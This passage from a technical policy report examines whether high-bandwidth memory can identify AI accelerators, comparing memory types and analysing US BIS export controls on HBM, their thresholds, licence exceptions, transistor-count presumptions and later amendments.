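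Checking for high-bandwidth memory would miss a much smaller share of the accelerators' total computing power than of their number. The RTX Pro 6000 does about 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's B300. If 32% of the chips were RTX Pro 6000s and the rest were B300s, the RTX cards would provide less than 10% of the total computing power. The real share is probably even lower, since many of the cheaper chips are slower than the RTX Pro 6000.

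It is also unclear how many of these cards count as AI accelerators. Nvidia sells the L40S and the RTX Pro 6000 for graphics and design work as well as AI, and the RTX Pro 6000 uses the same processor design as the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card. An inspector couldn't solve the problem by looking for GDDR instead, because they would find millions of gaming cards.

The Rubin CPX was at first a clearer case. Nvidia announced it in September 2025 as an AI accelerator for reading prompts, with 128 GB of GDDR7. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* explains that arithmetic usually limits the speed of reading prompts, so paying for HBM seemed unnecessary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) adds that GDDR7 would have used much less power than HBM.

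By March 2026, Nvidia had dropped the CPX from its roadmap and was promoting the Groq LPU instead. PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light* cited a Korean report that suppliers had received no orders for the CPX's circuit boards or memory. But in September, 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* reported Kuo's finding that Nvidia had revived the project with a new design. The new design has 168 GB of HBM4, and Kuo expects production to begin in the first quarter of 2027.

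If Kuo is right, the chip that would have been the most important AI accelerator with graphics memory will now use HBM. Kuo stresses capacity as well as speed. Eight of the new chips would together have 1.34 TB of memory, enough for most long prompts and the caches they produce. This suggests that even a chip for reading prompts can benefit from HBM, although it is only one case and the design could change again.

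### Low-power memory

LPDDR is a low-power memory that costs less per gigabyte than HBM, so designers can afford to use a lot of it. Qualcomm's AI200, an accelerator for running models that was announced in October 2025, has 768 GB of LPDDR per card. Two cards could hold the trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight, and one could hold it at 4 bits.

Qualcomm didn't give the card's bandwidth in its announcement. If a model filled all 768 GB and used all its weights for each token, the card would need 7.7 TB/s to generate ten tokens per second for one user. That is almost the bandwidth of a B200, which has eight HBM stacks. LPDDR is unlikely to reach it, so the model would probably generate fewer than ten tokens per second.

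Many large models, however, are divided into parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its one trillion weights per token, or 16 GB at 4 bits each. A card with an assumed 1 TB/s of bandwidth could read them 62 times per second, which is fast enough for a chatbot. Such models need a lot of memory but read little of it for each token, which suits LPDDR. The advantage shrinks when a card serves many users at once, because their tokens need different experts and the card has to read most of the weights.

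Qualcomm's first major customer, the Saudi company Humain, plans to use 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI systems, starting in 2026. At 160 kilowatts per rack, this would be at most 1,250 racks. Intel's Crescent Island is also for running models, and the design Intel announced in 2025 has 160 GB of LPDDR5X. Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026, so few are likely to be in use yet.

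Meta's earlier MTIA chips show that LPDDR can work at a larger scale. Meta designed them to choose which posts and ads to show, which involves looking up a few entries in enormous tables and then doing a fairly small calculation. The second generation has 128 GB of LPDDR5 with only 205 GB/s of bandwidth, plus 256 MB of much faster SRAM for the calculation. Running a language model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, it could generate at most three tokens per second. Meta said in 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but didn't give numbers for each generation. Its newer versions, which are also meant for language models, use HBM.

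Like GDDR, LPDDR is useless as a marker, because phones and laptops contain it too.

### Stacked memory outside the HBM standard

A memory maker can stack DRAM dies without following the HBM standard. Huawei may be doing this for its Ascend 950 series. In September 2025, it announced two versions of the chip with memory it had developed itself. The 950PR has 128 GB of a cheaper memory called HiBL 1.0, with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, and the 950DT has 144 GB of HiZQ 2.0, with 4 TB/s.

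Huawei calls both types HBM but has published little about their design and hasn't said who makes them. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM, even though no Chinese memory maker yet produces HBM in volume.

According to published figures, Nvidia's main accelerators with HBM can read their full memory about 25 to 67 times per second. The 950DT can do so 28 times per second, the same as the B300. Four 36 GB stacks with 1 TB/s each would match its specifications, and both figures are possible for HBM3E. Its HiZQ memory is therefore probably similar to ordinary HBM. The 950PR can read its full memory only 13 times per second, slightly fewer than Nvidia's cards with graphics memory. Its HiBL memory probably has fewer or slower data lines than HBM of the same capacity.

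If Huawei places stacks of this memory beside the processor, a camera or an X-ray should reveal them just as it would reveal HBM. An electronic check is less reliable, because Huawei may have changed the test port or the identification register, and the 2015 HBM standard has no maker code for Huawei. The contacts on the processor could also be spaced differently from the standard pattern, so an inspector looking for that pattern might miss this memory.

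An agreement that defined HBM as memory that meets the JEDEC standard could therefore fail to cover Huawei's chips. Defining it as any DRAM stack beside a processor should cover them. The US export control applies whether or not the memory meets the standard.

Memory stacked directly on the processor would be harder to recognise than HBM. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is turning to custom designs of this kind because US restrictions keep it from buying tools for making HBM, according to *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026). Chinese companies have made several sample chips and are working on projects for customers. It isn't known whether the memory can match HBM for running AI models, how much it will cost or what share of the chips will work.

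Stacking memory on the processor is attractive mainly because it allows many more connections. In a method called hybrid bonding, a manufacturer presses the copper contacts of two dies directly together. Neighbouring contacts can be less than 10 micrometres apart, compared with 55 under an HBM stack, so at least 30 times as many connections fit in the same area. But the processor heats the DRAM, which makes its stored charge leak faster, and a fault in either die can ruin both.

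An inspector looking from above would see a single block instead of a processor with memory stacks around it. An X-ray might not help much, because there are no solder bumps and the copper contacts are tiny. The inspector would probably have to cut through a sample or check the factory's records of which wafers it bonded together.

American AI accelerators may pose the same problem. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia's next major LPU, the LP40, will have DRAM from SK Hynix bonded to the processor in this way. The chip would have stacked memory from a leading HBM maker, but no HBM.

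### Training without HBM

No frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is publicly known to have been trained mainly on chips without HBM. Nvidia uses its Rubin GPUs for training and the LPUs only to run models. Google and Amazon train large models on their own chips, which also use HBM.

Arithmetic often limits training more than bandwidth does, so this doesn't prove that training needs HBM. The RTX Pro 6000 can do about 310 16-bit operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with about 280 for the B200, so its memory is only slightly slower than the B200's relative to its arithmetic.

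Memory capacity also limits the graphics card. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips also store corrections to the weights and running averages of past corrections. A trillion-weight model would need 16 TB, which is 56 Rubin GPUs, 167 RTX Pro 6000 cards or 32,000 LPUs, before counting any intermediate results. The number of chips needed practically rules out the LPU, but not the graphics card.

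Slow communication between chips is the larger problem. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and the RTX Pro 6000 can send only about 64 GB/s over its standard server connection, compared with 900 GB/s over the B200's dedicated links. A company could build a chip with both graphics memory and fast links. Frontier models aren't trained on graphics memory partly because Nvidia has chosen not to sell such a chip.

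Cerebras is the best evidence that large-scale training is possible without HBM. SiliconANGLE reports that Cerebras rents out services for both training and running models, and the company's *Prospectus Summary* says that many customers have trained models more than ten times faster than on GPUs of the same generation. To train a model that doesn't fit on its wafer-sized chip, the system keeps the weights in separate memory units and sends them to the chip one layer at a time. The chip uses each weight for thousands of tokens before it needs the next layer, so the slower connection to the memory units has little effect on training speed.

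The models known to have been trained on these systems used far less compute than frontier models, though. Jais, an Arabic and English model from 2023 with 30 billion weights, was trained on 427 billion tokens using Cerebras wafers. At six operations per weight per token, its training took about 8 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 from the same year. OpenAI is buying its Cerebras capacity to run models, not to train them.

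Training models also increasingly involves running them. In reinforcement learning, now a major part of training, a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A company could generate the answers on LPUs or Cerebras wafers and use a smaller number of GPUs with HBM to update the weights. An inspector who counted only the HBM would underestimate how much training the company could do.

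## The December 2024 US export control and its measure of bandwidth density

On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, added HBM to its list of controlled goods under the code 3A090.c. Since the end of that month, sellers have needed US permission to send HBM stacks to China. The text of the new item appears in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

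BIS already restricted finished AI chips, but Chinese companies were designing their own and buying the memory for them abroad. BIS cites this dependence on imported HBM as its reason for the control, which aims to slow China's production of AI chips. BIS treats HBM mainly as a component of AI chips, but it had to write a definition that separates HBM from every other kind of memory. Anyone who wants to use HBM to identify AI accelerators needs such a definition too.

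### What item 3A090.c covers

The item covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the stack or package

If the stack is inside a package, the exporter has to use the bandwidth of the whole packaged device and the area of the package. For example, two HBM3 stacks of 819 GB/s each in a memory-only package of 400 square millimetres would have a density of 4.1 GB/s per square millimetre, compared with about 6.8 for either stack alone.

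The definition includes any DRAM above the threshold, whether or not it follows the JEDEC standard for HBM, so a company can't avoid the control by changing the interface or renaming the product. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold.

BIS chose density because a processor can combine many stacks, and it was concerned that chip designers could otherwise switch to more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. For example, a rule covering any stack faster than 500 GB/s would cover an HBM3 stack of 819 GB/s but miss two half-size stacks of about 410 GB/s each, which would give a processor the same total bandwidth in the same area. Density is about 6.8 GB/s per square millimeter in both cases.

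### HBM compared with other memory

Calculating bandwidth density requires the memory's area as well as its bandwidth. Micron's *HBM3E Product Brief* lists a stack as 11 by 11 millimetres, or 121 square millimetres. The table below uses this area for every generation of HBM, although real stacks vary in size.

*NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* describes a graphics memory chip with 32 data lines at 24 gigabits per second each, about the top speed of GDDR6, for a total of 96 GB/s. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 512 lines of GDDR7 and a bandwidth of about 1.8 TB/s, so each 32-line chip provides about 112 GB/s. The LPDDR5X figure is for a package with 32 lines at 8.5 gigabits per second each. The areas for these three types are assumptions based on typical package sizes of about 12 by 14 millimetres for graphics memory and 8 by 12.4 millimetres for LPDDR5X.

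| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area at which density would be 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 121 | 2.5 | 154 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 121 | 3.8 | 231 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | 410 |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 121 | 10.4 | 627 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 121 | 16.9 | 1,024 |
| GDDR6 | 96 | 168 | 0.57 | 48 |
| GDDR7 | 112 | 168 | 0.67 | 56 |
| LPDDR5X | 34 | 99 | 0.34 | 17 |

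Even HBM2, which dates from 2016, has almost four times the bandwidth density of GDDR7, and HBM4 has about 25 times. A GDDR7 chip in the same package would need three times its current bandwidth to reach the threshold, so ordinary graphics memory is unlikely to come under the control soon. The last column shows that errors in the assumed areas hardly matter for most of the table. An HBM4 stack could be eight times as large as assumed and still exceed the threshold, while a GDDR7 package would have to shrink by two-thirds to reach it.

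HBM2 is the exception, because its density is close to 2 GB/s per square millimetre and many products run it below its top speed. Each stack on AMD's Virtex UltraScale+ FPGAs provides 230 GB/s. If a stack measured 121 square millimetres, its density would be 1.9, just under the threshold. If BIS was right that all HBM then in production exceeded 2, these stacks must be smaller than 115 square millimetres or be rated for more bandwidth than the FPGA uses.

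The threshold therefore works well for distinguishing HBM from other memory. It can't be used to tell what kind of chip the memory is for, because an HBM2E stack has the same bandwidth density in an AI accelerator as in an internet router.

### Who needs a licence

The control requires a seller to get a licence before sending HBM to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The seller also needs a licence to supply a company anywhere else in the world if that company or its parent is based in one of those places. A Korean company could therefore send HBM3E to its own plant in Vietnam without a licence, but would need one to send it to a Chinese company's plant there.

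BIS normally approves licence applications for companies whose headquarters and parent companies are outside Macau and the embargoed countries, such as a Korean company with a plant in China. It normally refuses the rest. BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed Cambodia from the list of embargoed countries in February 2026, so HBM shipments to Cambodia no longer need a licence unless another restriction applies.

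Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, and both are Korean. BIS can still regulate their sales through its foreign direct product rules, which extend US export law to certain goods made abroad. The rule for advanced computing goods applies in two situations:

- The product directly results from specified US technology or software.
- A factory made the product with major equipment that itself directly results from such technology or software.

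The second condition is very broad, because almost every chip factory uses American equipment or foreign equipment based on American technology. In guidance for a related part of the December rule, BIS states that companies can presume that any integrated circuit was made with such equipment. A stack can therefore need a US licence even if a Korean company designed it, made it in Korea and never shipped it through the United States.

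The exporter must write the code 3A090.c on the commercial invoice, which creates a paper record of HBM shipments.

### The exception for memory below 3.3

BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets some companies send slower HBM to China without applying for a licence. The memory's bandwidth density must be below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. On the figures in the table, HBM2 qualifies, but HBM2E and later generations do not.

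The boundary between HBM2 and HBM2E is not as clean as these figures suggest:

- A full-speed HBM2 stack stays below 3.3 only if its area is more than 93 square millimetres. Some early stacks were about that size, so the fastest HBM2 could be on either side.
- An HBM2E stack of 121 square millimetres would qualify if its rated bandwidth were under about 399 GB/s. The stacks on AMD's Alveo V80 card provide 410 GB/s, which gives a density of 3.4, only slightly too high.

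The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in a country in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes South Korea and Japan. The exporter can't have a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The buyer must be the designer of the chip that will contain the memory. A Chinese designer can be the buyer unless another restriction bars it from receiving the memory.

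The exporter must ship the stacks directly to the plant that will package them. It can't sell to distributors or use other intermediaries, apart from freight and customs agents that the plant hires. The plant can't be at a site in China that makes advanced chips. These conditions are meant to prevent anyone from diverting the memory on the way.

The next step depends on who owns the packaging plant. If its owner is from the United States or a partner country, the plant confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks in them and compares the total with the number it shipped before sending the chips to the designer. If the numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter must stop and find out why. If it can't explain the discrepancy, it must report the discrepancy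 to BIS within 60 days.

This is a small working version of the stack counts that an inspector of AI chips might use, and failed packages complicate it in the same way. If an exporter sends a plant 10,000 stacks for chips with four stacks each, and the packaging yield is 98%, the plant returns 2,450 good chips containing 9,800 stacks. The other 200 stacks, or 2%, are in scrapped packages. An honest plant would exceed the 1% limit on every order unless its yield was above 99%. It could presumably account for the difference by returning the scrapped packages or documenting what happened to them, but the exporter would still have to check.

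BIS expected to receive only about ten discrepancy reports a year. This suggests it expected few companies to use the exception, or expected them to explain most differences without its help.

The finished chips generally can't exceed the computing limits for AI chips. The exception is therefore mainly useful for FPGAs, network chips and CPUs with older HBM, the same products an inspector would count as false positives. It is also becoming less useful as memory makers move to newer generations.

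### The temporary licence and its end date

The December rule also included a temporary general licence, which allows a class of shipments without individual applications. It covered companies from outside China and the other embargoed countries that assemble, inspect, test or distribute products in those countries. They could continue to bring in HBM of any speed, as long as the AI chips containing it were for users outside those countries and not for Chinese companies abroad.

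The licence has another provision for HBM that is built into products outside the controls on AI chips. Companies can export these products to any country, subject to the other export rules. BIS gives consumer electronics as the reason.

The licence appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to the paragraph of the rules that requires a licence for AI chips, but the requirement for HBM is in a different paragraph. Read literally, it would not remove the need for an HBM licence. But it also lists 3A090.c among the goods it covers, so BIS clearly meant to include HBM.

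The temporary licence for HBM ends on December 31, 2026. BIS described its term as one year, although it is slightly more than two. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have extended the licence. Its latest major amendment, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), changes ten parts of the export regulations, but not the part that contains the licence.

If it expires, foreign companies with plants in China will need individual licences to bring in newer HBM, because the 3.3 exception covers only the older memory. BIS normally approves such applications, so the main effects would probably be delay and paperwork. The effect would be larger if BIS processed the applications slowly.

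### The new definition of advanced DRAM

Controls on finished HBM would achieve less if Chinese factories could make their own. Since October 2022, BIS had restricted supplies to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and its definition of these chips included some types of DRAM. The December rule expanded that definition to include HBM.

The old definition covered DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a chip's densest repeating pattern. A factory could make better memory without reducing this distance by using a more compact cell or stacking the dies. BIS found that the old definition therefore failed to cover HBM.

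The new definition measures the memory directly. BIS revised the definition six weeks later in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

| Test | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a memory cell | Below 0.0019 square micrometres | Below 0.0026 square micrometres |
| Memory density | Above 0.288 gigabits per mm² | Above 0.20 gigabits per mm² |
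| Through-silicon vias in each die | No test | More than 3,000 |

DRAM counts as advanced if it meets any one of these tests. Memory density here means capacity divided by area, regardless of speed. For a stack, BIS divides the total capacity of all the dies by the area of the stack, counted once, so the definition covers HBM made from older dies. For example, an 8 GB HBM2 stack has eight dies of 8 gigabits each and an area of 121 square millimetres. One die over that area provides 0.07 gigabits per square millimetre, well below the limit, but all eight together provide 0.53, well above it. Micron's 36 GB version of HBM3E reaches 2.4.

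BIS took its original limits from an industry roadmap, which uses a theoretical model of DRAM with an 18-nanometre half-pitch. The cells that factories actually make at that level are larger, so BIS found that the definition missed some factories it had meant to restrict. In January it loosened the limits so that the definition would cover them.

BIS also corrected a unit error. The December definition gave its density limit in gigabits, but an explanatory note used gigabytes for capacity, which are eight times as large. Under the note as written, Micron's 24 GB stack had a density of 0.198, below the limit of 0.288, while the correct figure in gigabits is 1.6. A factory could have used the mistake to argue that it wasn't making advanced memory.

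The test for through-silicon vias doesn't depend on capacity or on the size of the memory cells. It may also help identify dies made for HBM but not yet stacked, since a die for an ordinary memory module has little use for thousands of vias.

In the same December rule, BIS restricted machines that etch the deep, narrow holes for these vias. The controls therefore cover the tools for making HBM, the factories that make it and the finished stacks. A factory can fall under the definition of advanced DRAM even if it makes no HBM, because dense conventional DRAM can also meet the first two tests. This makes the definition a poor way to identify HBM, unlike the bandwidth threshold in 3A090.c.

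### Memory inside a finished chip

Item 3A090.c no longer covers HBM once it is in the same package as a processor, provided that the package's dominant function is processing. BIS then judges the whole chip by its computing power, as it would a chip without HBM, and does not control the memory separately.

BIS says it is concerned about HBM sold on its own, which a buyer can attach to any processor. It considers the existing limits on finished chips sufficient for memory that is already attached, so the control excludes that memory. Without this exclusion, every router chip or scientific CPU with HBM would need a licence for export to China, however weak its processor.

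A stack doesn't qualify for the exclusion just because its base die contains logic circuits, since those circuits only serve the memory. The same should be true of Nvidia's NVHBM, even though its base die contains the memory controller. A base die that did some of the processor's arithmetic would be harder to classify, because the rule gives no numerical test for a package's dominant function.

For finished chips, the main measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP):

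TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter has to use the one that gives the highest TPP. The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. (This counts only dies made with modern, three-dimensional transistors.)

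BIS's February 2025 correction to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures* contains the full set of limits. A chip belongs to the more tightly controlled group, 3A090.a, if it meets either of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

A second group, 3A090.b, covers chips with a performance density below 5.92 that meet either of these conditions:

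- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

Chips that aren't for data centres are exempt from both groups if their TPP is below 4,800.

The table applies these limits to four chips with HBM. The FPGA is an invented example, roughly the scale of AMD's V80. It has 10,000 arithmetic blocks that each do three 8-bit multiplications and additions a billion times per second.

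| Chip | Operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu A64FX (CPU) | 13.5 trillion | 16 | 216 | Below all limits |
| Example FPGA | 60 trillion | 8 | 480 | Below all limits |
| Nvidia H20 (AI accelerator) | 148 trillion | 16 | 2,368 | Below all limits |
| Nvidia H200 (AI accelerator) | 990 trillion | 16 | 15,840 | In 3A090.a |

Whether HBM needs a licence of its own depends on how it is packaged. Fujitsu would need a licence to send four loose HBM2 stacks to China, unless the exception applied. It would not need an HBM licence for the same four stacks packaged with an A64FX processor. The A64FX has less than a seventh of the computing power of the weakest chip that the TPP limits cover. Intel's Xeon Max, which has matrix instructions, could have a much higher TPP.

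The list of chips that the limits can cover explicitly includes FPGAs, along with GPUs, neural processors and custom chips. An FPGA with much more arithmetic hardware than the one in the table could therefore exceed the limits. How the user plans to use the chip doesn't affect its TPP, which measures the chip's maximum performance.

The H20 shows the main weakness of judging finished chips by TPP and performance density. Nvidia designed it for China, with a TPP just below the 2,400 limit. If it uses the full area of the H100's die, its performance density is about 2.9, which is also too low for the controls to apply. But its memory bandwidth is about 4 TB/s, compared with 4.8 TB/s for the H200. Memory bandwidth would limit the H20 to 114 tokens per second and the H200 to 137 when serving a single user with a 70-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight. The H20 could therefore generate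 an answer about 83% as fast as the H200, with only 15% of its computing power.

When the HBM control began, Nvidia could therefore sell H20s in China containing memory that would have needed a licence if exported there separately. The US government ended this in April 2025 with new restrictions on the H20. Controls based on TPP alone had not been enough, because TPP does not measure memory bandwidth.

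The presence of HBM attached to a processor also doesn't establish what a chip is for. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* reports that smugglers have exported HBM to China attached to weak processors so that others could reuse the memory.

### Amendments and objections since 2024

The definition of controlled HBM has changed little. BIS repeated the threshold of 2, the formula and the exclusion for processors in its February 2025 correction. Most later amendments concern finished chips.

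The most relevant of these took effect in January 2026. BIS began to consider licences for some advanced chips case by case, instead of expecting to refuse them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The H200 meets both conditions, but the newer B200 meets neither, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

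BIS now uses bandwidth to judge finished chips too, but it looks at their total bandwidth. For loose stacks it uses density, because a buyer can combine as many as will fit. A finished chip has a fixed number of stacks, so its total bandwidth is a better guide to how fast it can run a model. The January policy also makes the treatment of memory less consistent. A Chinese company may be able to get a licence for an H200, which contains 141 GB of HBM3E, while BIS would normally refuse it a licence for the same memory on its own. This makes more sense as a way to slow China's production of AI chips than as a way to limit the amount of HBM in China.

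In November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies over the internet (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The HBM control could not have stopped these companies from using AI chips remotely, because the memory stays outside China and belongs to someone else. The same amendment added licence requirements for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US companies. BIS mentions no change to the HBM control in its summary of the amendment.

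Companies had concerns about the December 2024 rule from the start, and BIS introduced the temporary licence partly to give them time to adjust. It also moved the deadline for public comments from the end of January 2025 to mid-March so that they could study the January amendments first. In China, within a day of the announcement, four industry associations called American chips unsafe and advised their members to buy elsewhere. They objected to the new controls as a whole, not specifically to the HBM item.

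Other critics consider the controls too weak. A February 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers argued that significant gaps in US HBM policy were helping China catch up. The evidence of gaps is strong for finished chips, as the H20 shows, but weaker for the density threshold. On the available figures, the threshold covers every recent generation of HBM and excludes graphics and phone memory by a wide margin.

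The control remained in force in December 2026. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) reports that US rules were still restricting foreign shipments of HBM to China, where CXMT had begun limited production of HBM3E.

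## How well attached memory works as a test for AI chips

The December 2024 control covers loose HBM stacks. Other US rules use attached memory, usually together with a second measurement, to help identify finished AI chips. Manufacturers such as TSMC need this help because they make chips designed by other companies, which can lie about a chip's performance to evade export controls.

### The October 2023 warning sign

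BIS first used HBM as a sign of an AI chip in its 2023 rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule gave chip manufacturers several new "red flags", or signs that a sale may break export law. Red Flag 19 applies to any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that make up its circuits), and to any computer or component that contains this combination. BIS considered such a product highly likely to need a licence, whatever the customer said about its performance.

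A red flag requires the manufacturer to find out who will use the chip, for what purpose and in which country. If the answers don't resolve the concern, it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence. The designer of a large router chip with HBM might lose some time, but could still get the chip made. Such a rule can work despite many false positives, but false negatives are more serious because the manufacturer gets no warning.

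By January 2025, BIS had found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed its performance limits. Nvidia's H200 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,840, so a chip of the same design with half as many transistors would have a TPP of about 7,920, well above the limit of 4,800.

A designer could also split a large chip into smaller dies. For example, it could order dies of 45 billion transistors each from a manufacturer, then pay a packaging house to join two of them and add HBM. The manufacturer would not see that the finished chip has 90 billion transistors or that it includes HBM.

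Manufacturers often had no other way to check a designer's claims. Some contracts barred them from analysing the design file, and BIS notes that a chip's performance can be hard to work out from the file anyway. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also describes how manufacturers struggled to detect false claims.

### The January 2025 presumption

BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Under its January 2025 rule, manufacturers and packaging houses must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the tightly controlled group 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. "Advanced" here means that the manufacturer used a 16/14-nanometre process or a newer one, or three-dimensional transistors. That includes the main processors in recent phones and laptops, so the rule needs a way to let ordinary chips through. It provides three:

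1. An approved or authorised designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, and these show that it is not in 3A090.a.
2. The manufacturer packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package is within certain limits on transistors and HBM.
3. An approved packaging house packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Cisco and Google's parent, Alphabet. Authorised designers are companies from Taiwan and certain partner countries that agree to give the manufacturer information about themselves, which the manufacturer passes on to BIS. Transistor counts and HBM therefore matter mainly for chips from smaller or less well-known designers.

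The transistor limit applies to the whole package. The manufacturer or packaging house adds up the transistors on all the advanced logic dies, so a designer can no longer get under the limit by splitting a chip into smaller dies if the attestation is honest.

The quick way to count the transistors on a die is to multiply its area by the largest number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. BIS acknowledges that this can give a figure far above the true one. The H100, for example, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. If its process could fit 138 million, the quick method would give 112 billion. For borderline cases, a company can instead use standard design software to count the transistors in the layout file.

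### When HBM changes the outcome

A package with fewer than 30 billion transistors passes, with or without HBM. The rule also sets higher limits for packages without HBM, starting in 2027. The table shows the limits as they appear in the text.

| Year in which the shipment is completed | Limit with HBM (billion transistors) | Limit without HBM (billion transistors) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 | 30 |
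| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
| 2028 | 30 | 30 |
| 2029 and later | 30 | 40 |

HBM therefore makes no difference to the outcome before January 1, 2027. A package with 28 billion transistors passes even if it has HBM. A package with 33 billion transistors and no HBM fails before that date, but would pass in 2027, fail in 2028 and pass again in 2029.

The rule sets a limit of 35 billion transistors for shipments completed "in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later, but omits 2028. This is probably an oversight, and BIS most likely meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028. Under another paragraph of the rule, companies are to presume that packages with *fewer* than 30 billion transistors are controlled. This also appears to be a mistake, because BIS describes the opposite presumption in its own explanation of the rule.

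Even from 2027, HBM will decide few cases, because it will matter only for packages with 30 to 35 billion transistors, and later 30 to 40 billion. Apple's M1 Pro, a 2021 laptop chip with about 34 billion transistors and no HBM, is in that range, but Apple is an approved designer and doesn't need to rely on the absence of HBM.

### Changes to the presumption in 2026

The presumption is still in force. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* postponed a deadline for authorised designers to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied for approved status, and under the original rule its authorised status lasts 180 days from the application.

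BIS's remote-access rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, then reduced the ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the changes affect designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depend on where they or their ultimate parents are based. Designers from China, Russia or other listed countries of concern, or from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, can no longer use a transistor count to overcome the presumption, as reported by 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. They can now overcome it only by becoming approved or authorised.

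According to one source, BIS wanted to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into dies below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese factories. This suggests that BIS doesn't fully trust a physical test when it suspects the chip's designer.

The November rule also formally ended the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. A correction in the Federal Register (2025) had confirmed that requirement in February 2025. It came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS says it never enforced. A chip that fails the transistor test now needs a licence only for certain destinations, customers and uses. The test could still matter if, for example, a Japanese designer without approved or authorised status wanted its chips packaged in Malaysia. More designers may be in this position in 2027, when authorised status becomes harder to keep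 and HBM begins to affect the limits.

### Industry objections

In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly the whole US chip industry by revenue, objected to several parts of the presumption. It asked BIS to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they were far below the existing thresholds and unlikely to be used to train AI. As a fallback, it proposed exempting only the chips in this group that lacked HBM or an equivalent, such as a direct connection to another die.

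Chips this small can already qualify under the 30-billion-transistor limit, so the exemption would mainly reduce paperwork. But it could also let some controlled chips through. A small chip with the same TPP per transistor as the H200 would need only about 8 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600. Its performance density would be about 19, high enough to put it in 3A090.a. One such chip would have a tenth of the H200's computing power, making it a poor choice for training large models, but ten in one package would be more of a concern. The fallback is safer because it would exclude chips designed to be joined to each other or to HBM.

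The association also pointed out a problem with timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the manufacturer must have the packaging house's attestation before it ships the wafers. But the attestation concerns the finished package, which doesn't exist yet, so the packaging house can only describe what it plans to build, using details it may have to get from the manufacturer. The association asked BIS to drop this requirement for shipments to approved packaging houses.

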